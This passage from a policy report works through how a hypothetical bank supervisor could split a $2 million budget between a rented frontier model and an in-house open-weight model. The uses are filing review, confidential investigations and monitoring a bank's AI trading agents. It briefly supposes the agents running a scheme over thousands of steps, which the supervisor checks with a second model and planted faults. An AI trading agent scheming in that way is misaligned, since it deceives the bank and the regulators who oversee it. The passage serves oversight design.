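| Small public versions | Insight into the closed model | High | High | Low, since the developer trained them | $0.1 million to $1.6 million per model, paid by the developer | Developers or legislators | The large model does things the small one can't |

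Overseers have good reason to combine designs, because the ones that do most for independence add no capability, and the ones that add the most capability leave the overseer reliant on somebody else. A bank supervisor can combine them without a new law.

### How a bank supervisor might spend $2 million

Suppose a supervisor has $2 million a year for AI tools and the staff who check their results. It must read 10,000 routine filings, run ten confidential investigations, and review one bank's 1,600 AI trading agents. The prices and detection rates are invented, and most come from the earlier examples. A frontier model costs $2.50 per million tokens, and an hour of a reviewer's time costs $100.

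The supervisor first spends $880,000, almost half the budget, to rent a server for an open-weight model and hire three engineers to run it, because the confidential investigations depend on it.

**Routine filings go to a rented frontier model**, even though the supervisor already has a server for its in-house model. At 100,000 tokens per filing, the frontier model costs $2,500 a year and saves about $111,000 in reviewers' time because it raises fewer false alarms. It also finds 80 bad filings instead of 60. The filings don't reveal the supervisor's suspicions to the supplier, but the contract has to protect the banks' data. If the supervisor loses access for a month, it can switch to the in-house model, which would add about $9,000 in review costs and miss one or two more bad filings.

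Banks can rent the same frontier model and test their drafts on it, so the supervisor also sets aside 400 hours for random checks. These cover 100 of the 1,000 filings where cheating would be most profitable, roughly the share needed to deter cheating in the earlier example.

**Confidential investigations stay on the in-house model.** A leaked question about hidden losses could start a run on the bank, and no increase in the detection rate is worth that risk. The in-house model's weakness matters less here because investigators already have a suspicion to pursue. They can demand records from the bank's trading partners, question its staff and spend 3,000 hours reading what the model finds. If they get stuck, they can ask a frontier model a general question, such as how an unusual derivative works, without mentioning the bank.

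**Reviewing the trading agents takes several tools.** The agents produced about 100 billion tokens of records in the last quarter. Ordinary software first checks their orders against the stock exchange's records, which would reveal missing or altered trades. A frontier model then reads the agents' records, which costs $250,000. The supervisor uses a frontier model because a scheme could extend over thousands of steps, and open-weight models have fallen furthest behind on long tasks. The bank's agents run on Claude, so the supervisor rents Gemini. The bank knows about the review, so secrecy matters less than in an investigation.

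The in-house model also reads a random tenth of the records to check Gemini's work. At 10,000 tokens a second, this takes about 12 days. Reading everything would take 116 days and leave no capacity for the investigations. The bank has to limit how much money its agents can risk until the supervisor has shown that it can find planted faults in their records.

| Item | Models and machines | Staff | Total |
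|---|---|---|---|
| In-house server and engineers | $280,000 | $600,000 | $880,000 |
| Routine filings | $2,500 | $151,200 | $153,700 |
| Confidential investigations | On the in-house server | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Trading agents | $250,000 | $300,000 | $550,000 |
| Reserve | | | $116,300 |

The reserve is there in case the supervisor loses Gemini during the review. A second server for 116 days would cost about $89,000. That would be enough for the open-weight model to read all the agents' records, though it would probably miss more than Gemini would.

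A supervisor with only $500,000 couldn't pay for the server and engineers. Four such supervisors could share them for $220,000 each and encrypt their files separately. They would have to agree in advance whose investigation goes first if two banks get into trouble in the same week.
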